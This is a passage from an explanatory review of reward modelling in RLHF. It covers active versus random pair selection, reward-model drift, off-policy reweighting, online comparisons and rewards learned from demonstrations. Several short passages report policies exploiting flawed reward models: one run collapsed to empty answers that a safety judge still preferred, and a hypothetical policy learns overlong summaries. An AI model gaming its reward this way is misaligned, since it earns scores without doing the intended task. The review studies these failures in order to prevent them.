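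The pool of answers probably explains much of the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues. Their 30 models differed greatly in ability, so a random pair often had a narrower gap in quality than the pool allowed. Oh and colleagues drew all the candidates from the current policy, which leaves less variation for a selection rule to use. They argue that such answers are already relevant to what the policy must learn, and that a model with strong pretraining needs little guidance.

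Training on the best and worst of one model's answers can work less well than training on a random pair. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model to score six answers from the same model, and in several cases DPO did better with the random pair. One possible reason is that when the six scores are similar, which answers score highest and lowest depends heavily on the reward model's errors.

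Noisy labels are a less likely explanation for Oh and colleagues' result, since random selection kept its lead when GPT-5 models were the judges. But noise in the test labels can hide real improvements. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three people labeled each pair in one data set. Training a reward model on single labels raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% on other single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three people agreed.

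The benefit of active selection also depends on the training method. Random pairs were a strong choice for Melikidze and colleagues' reward models, and they did well with IPO and SimPO when there were enough of them. The case for active selection is strongest for DPO with a varied pool and a small budget.

Oh and colleagues found that the one clear benefit of active selection was stability. With Beaver, a safety-oriented reward model, as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy on general benchmarks under random selection and none under active selection. Results varied widely between runs, and some runs collapsed. In one collapse, the policy gave an empty answer to all 16 test prompts, yet Beaver scored these answers higher than the starting model's more than 70% of the time.

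### A reward model for answers it has not seen

A reward model can fail like this when training moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the comparisons. Suppose readers prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 60 words. A reward model that can only represent a linear function of length will learn that longer is better, and the policy will learn to write 300-word summaries. A million more comparisons between summaries of 20 to 60 words would not correct this, because readers prefer longer summaries throughout that range.

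Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that comparing only the starting model's answers can limit the final policy. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the reward model that best fits those answers. If no setting of the network reproduces the judge exactly, that reward model is generally not the best fit for the current policy's answers, and the resulting policy can fall short of the best one however long training lasts.

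Their remedy reuses the old labels. It weights each comparison by how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is to write the two answers than the starting model $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, two rounds of reweighting raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of human raters. However, the method also lets the policy move further from the starting model, because it penalises distance from the latest version of the policy rather than from the starting model. In a separate single-run test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model.

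The weights are also hard to use at full strength, because a few comparisons would dominate. Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, so an answer that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely loses only about 10% of its weight. If the data contain no 300-word summaries, no weighting can show what readers think of them.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports measurements from a chat model in production. Every few weeks in late 2024, as the model and its users' conversations changed, the developers collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons they had so far. The table shows the share of the judges' choices that each version of the reward model predicted, for comparisons on fixed conversations.

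| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within weeks. In live conversations, where the judge chose between two answers at every turn, the model's accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. It rose to between 63% and 67% once the new data were included. The conversations changed along with the policy, so the change in policy does not explain the whole drop.

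An experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) held the prompts fixed and varied only which model wrote the answers. Training the reward model on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the much better answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve results on a medical benchmark with more objective scoring, so the extra data may have mainly taught the reward model which answers the judge scores highly.

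DPO can suffer from the same mismatch. In *CroCo* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs written by a smaller model improved it by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while training it on pairs it had written itself helped in 10 of 14 settings. Melikidze and colleagues' data also came from other models but worked well, perhaps because the responses in each pair differed much more in quality.

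Some rewards stay accurate despite the shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on a judge model whose stated probabilities of a correct answer had been calibrated beforehand. Over 100 steps of training, the gap between those probabilities and the policy's real accuracy averaged 0.074, against 0.141 for an ordinary version of the same judge, and the policy did not learn to inflate its scores. But these questions had an answer key, so the policy's phrasing could not change whether an answer was right, and there is no such key for taste in conversation.

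### Fresh comparisons during training

The direct solution is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In online RLHF, as the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, each round draws a prompt, has the current policy write two answers, sends them to the judge and retrains on all the comparisons so far. In the summary example, the judge would see the first summaries of more than 100 words soon after the policy began to write them, and retraining on its answers would bring the reward for those summaries back down. The September reward model in the table needed new labels rather than more old ones for the same reason.

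Prompts can also become outdated. *CharacterFlywheel* trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the first copy scored 10.6% higher than the second on a measure of how much people used the system. The result reflects engagement, which may differ from what users would endorse on reflection.

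Fresh comparisons also have a weakness, because the judge sees only what the policy writes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. If the reward model undervalues some kind of answer, the policy stops writing it, and later rounds contain no comparisons that could correct the mistake. A learner that chooses its own questions can fail in the same way if it skips a question because it is confident in a wrong answer.

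One way out is to make the reward model optimistic. The version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* chooses

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\min_r\left[\ell(r, D_t) - \alpha J^*(r)\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the judge's choices so far, and $J^*(r)$ is the return of the best policy under $r$, after allowing for the penalty. Among rewards that fit about equally well, this favours those that promise something better than the current behaviour. The policy then tries the promising answers, and the judge confirms or rejects them. Random pairs from the current policy keep the data relevant, but only some push of this kind makes the policy write what it would otherwise leave out.

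### Rewards from written demonstrations

Researchers can also learn rewards for language models from demonstrations, which are answers written by experts, instead of from comparisons. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes work that does this. It attributes the popularity of comparisons to how easily annotation scales, but notes that the labels are costly and noisy.

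In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) use adversarial imitation with a reward that a person can read. They describe each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model. They train a simple classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to tell the expert's answers from the policy's. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the expert wrote it. As the policy improves, they refit the classifier on the policy's latest answers.

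The expert was GPT-5.1, writing separately for adults and for children, and the policy was a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against that model before training, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Copying, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |
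| Copying, then DPO | not tested | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores only | not tested | 72.4% |
| Copying, then the two scores | not tested | 73.8% |

Inferring a reward did better than copying with 500 demonstrations, though the margins of error overlap slightly, and copying did better with 4,000. Sample complexity theory would suggest this, since the reward has only 44 coefficients for each audience and the policy has billions. But the reward leaves out whatever the eight numbers do not record, which copying can pick up given enough examples.

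The small number of demonstrations is partly misleading, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from an extensively trained model. When training started from the original model, maximising these two scores without any demonstrations did as well as the learned reward. The demonstrations made a difference when training continued after the model had learned to copy them. The learned reward then raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, while the raw scores lowered it. The demonstrations showed the levels of helpfulness, length and other features in the expert's answers, which maximising the scores would overshoot.

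These results also don't show how many comparisons one demonstration is worth. For DPO, Wiliński and colleagues made the pairs from the same data, with the expert's answer as the winner and the policy's as the loser, instead of collecting separate judgements. An expert also takes longer to write an answer than to choose between two.

Demonstrations do have an advantage when the policy changes during training. A comparison between two old answers becomes less relevant, and replacing it requires another judgement. An expert's answer stays useful as a contrast to whatever the policy writes now, so the learner can refit its reward many times without new judgements or demonstrations. But this reward only trains the policy to resemble the expert, while a judge can recognise an answer better than any the expert would have written.
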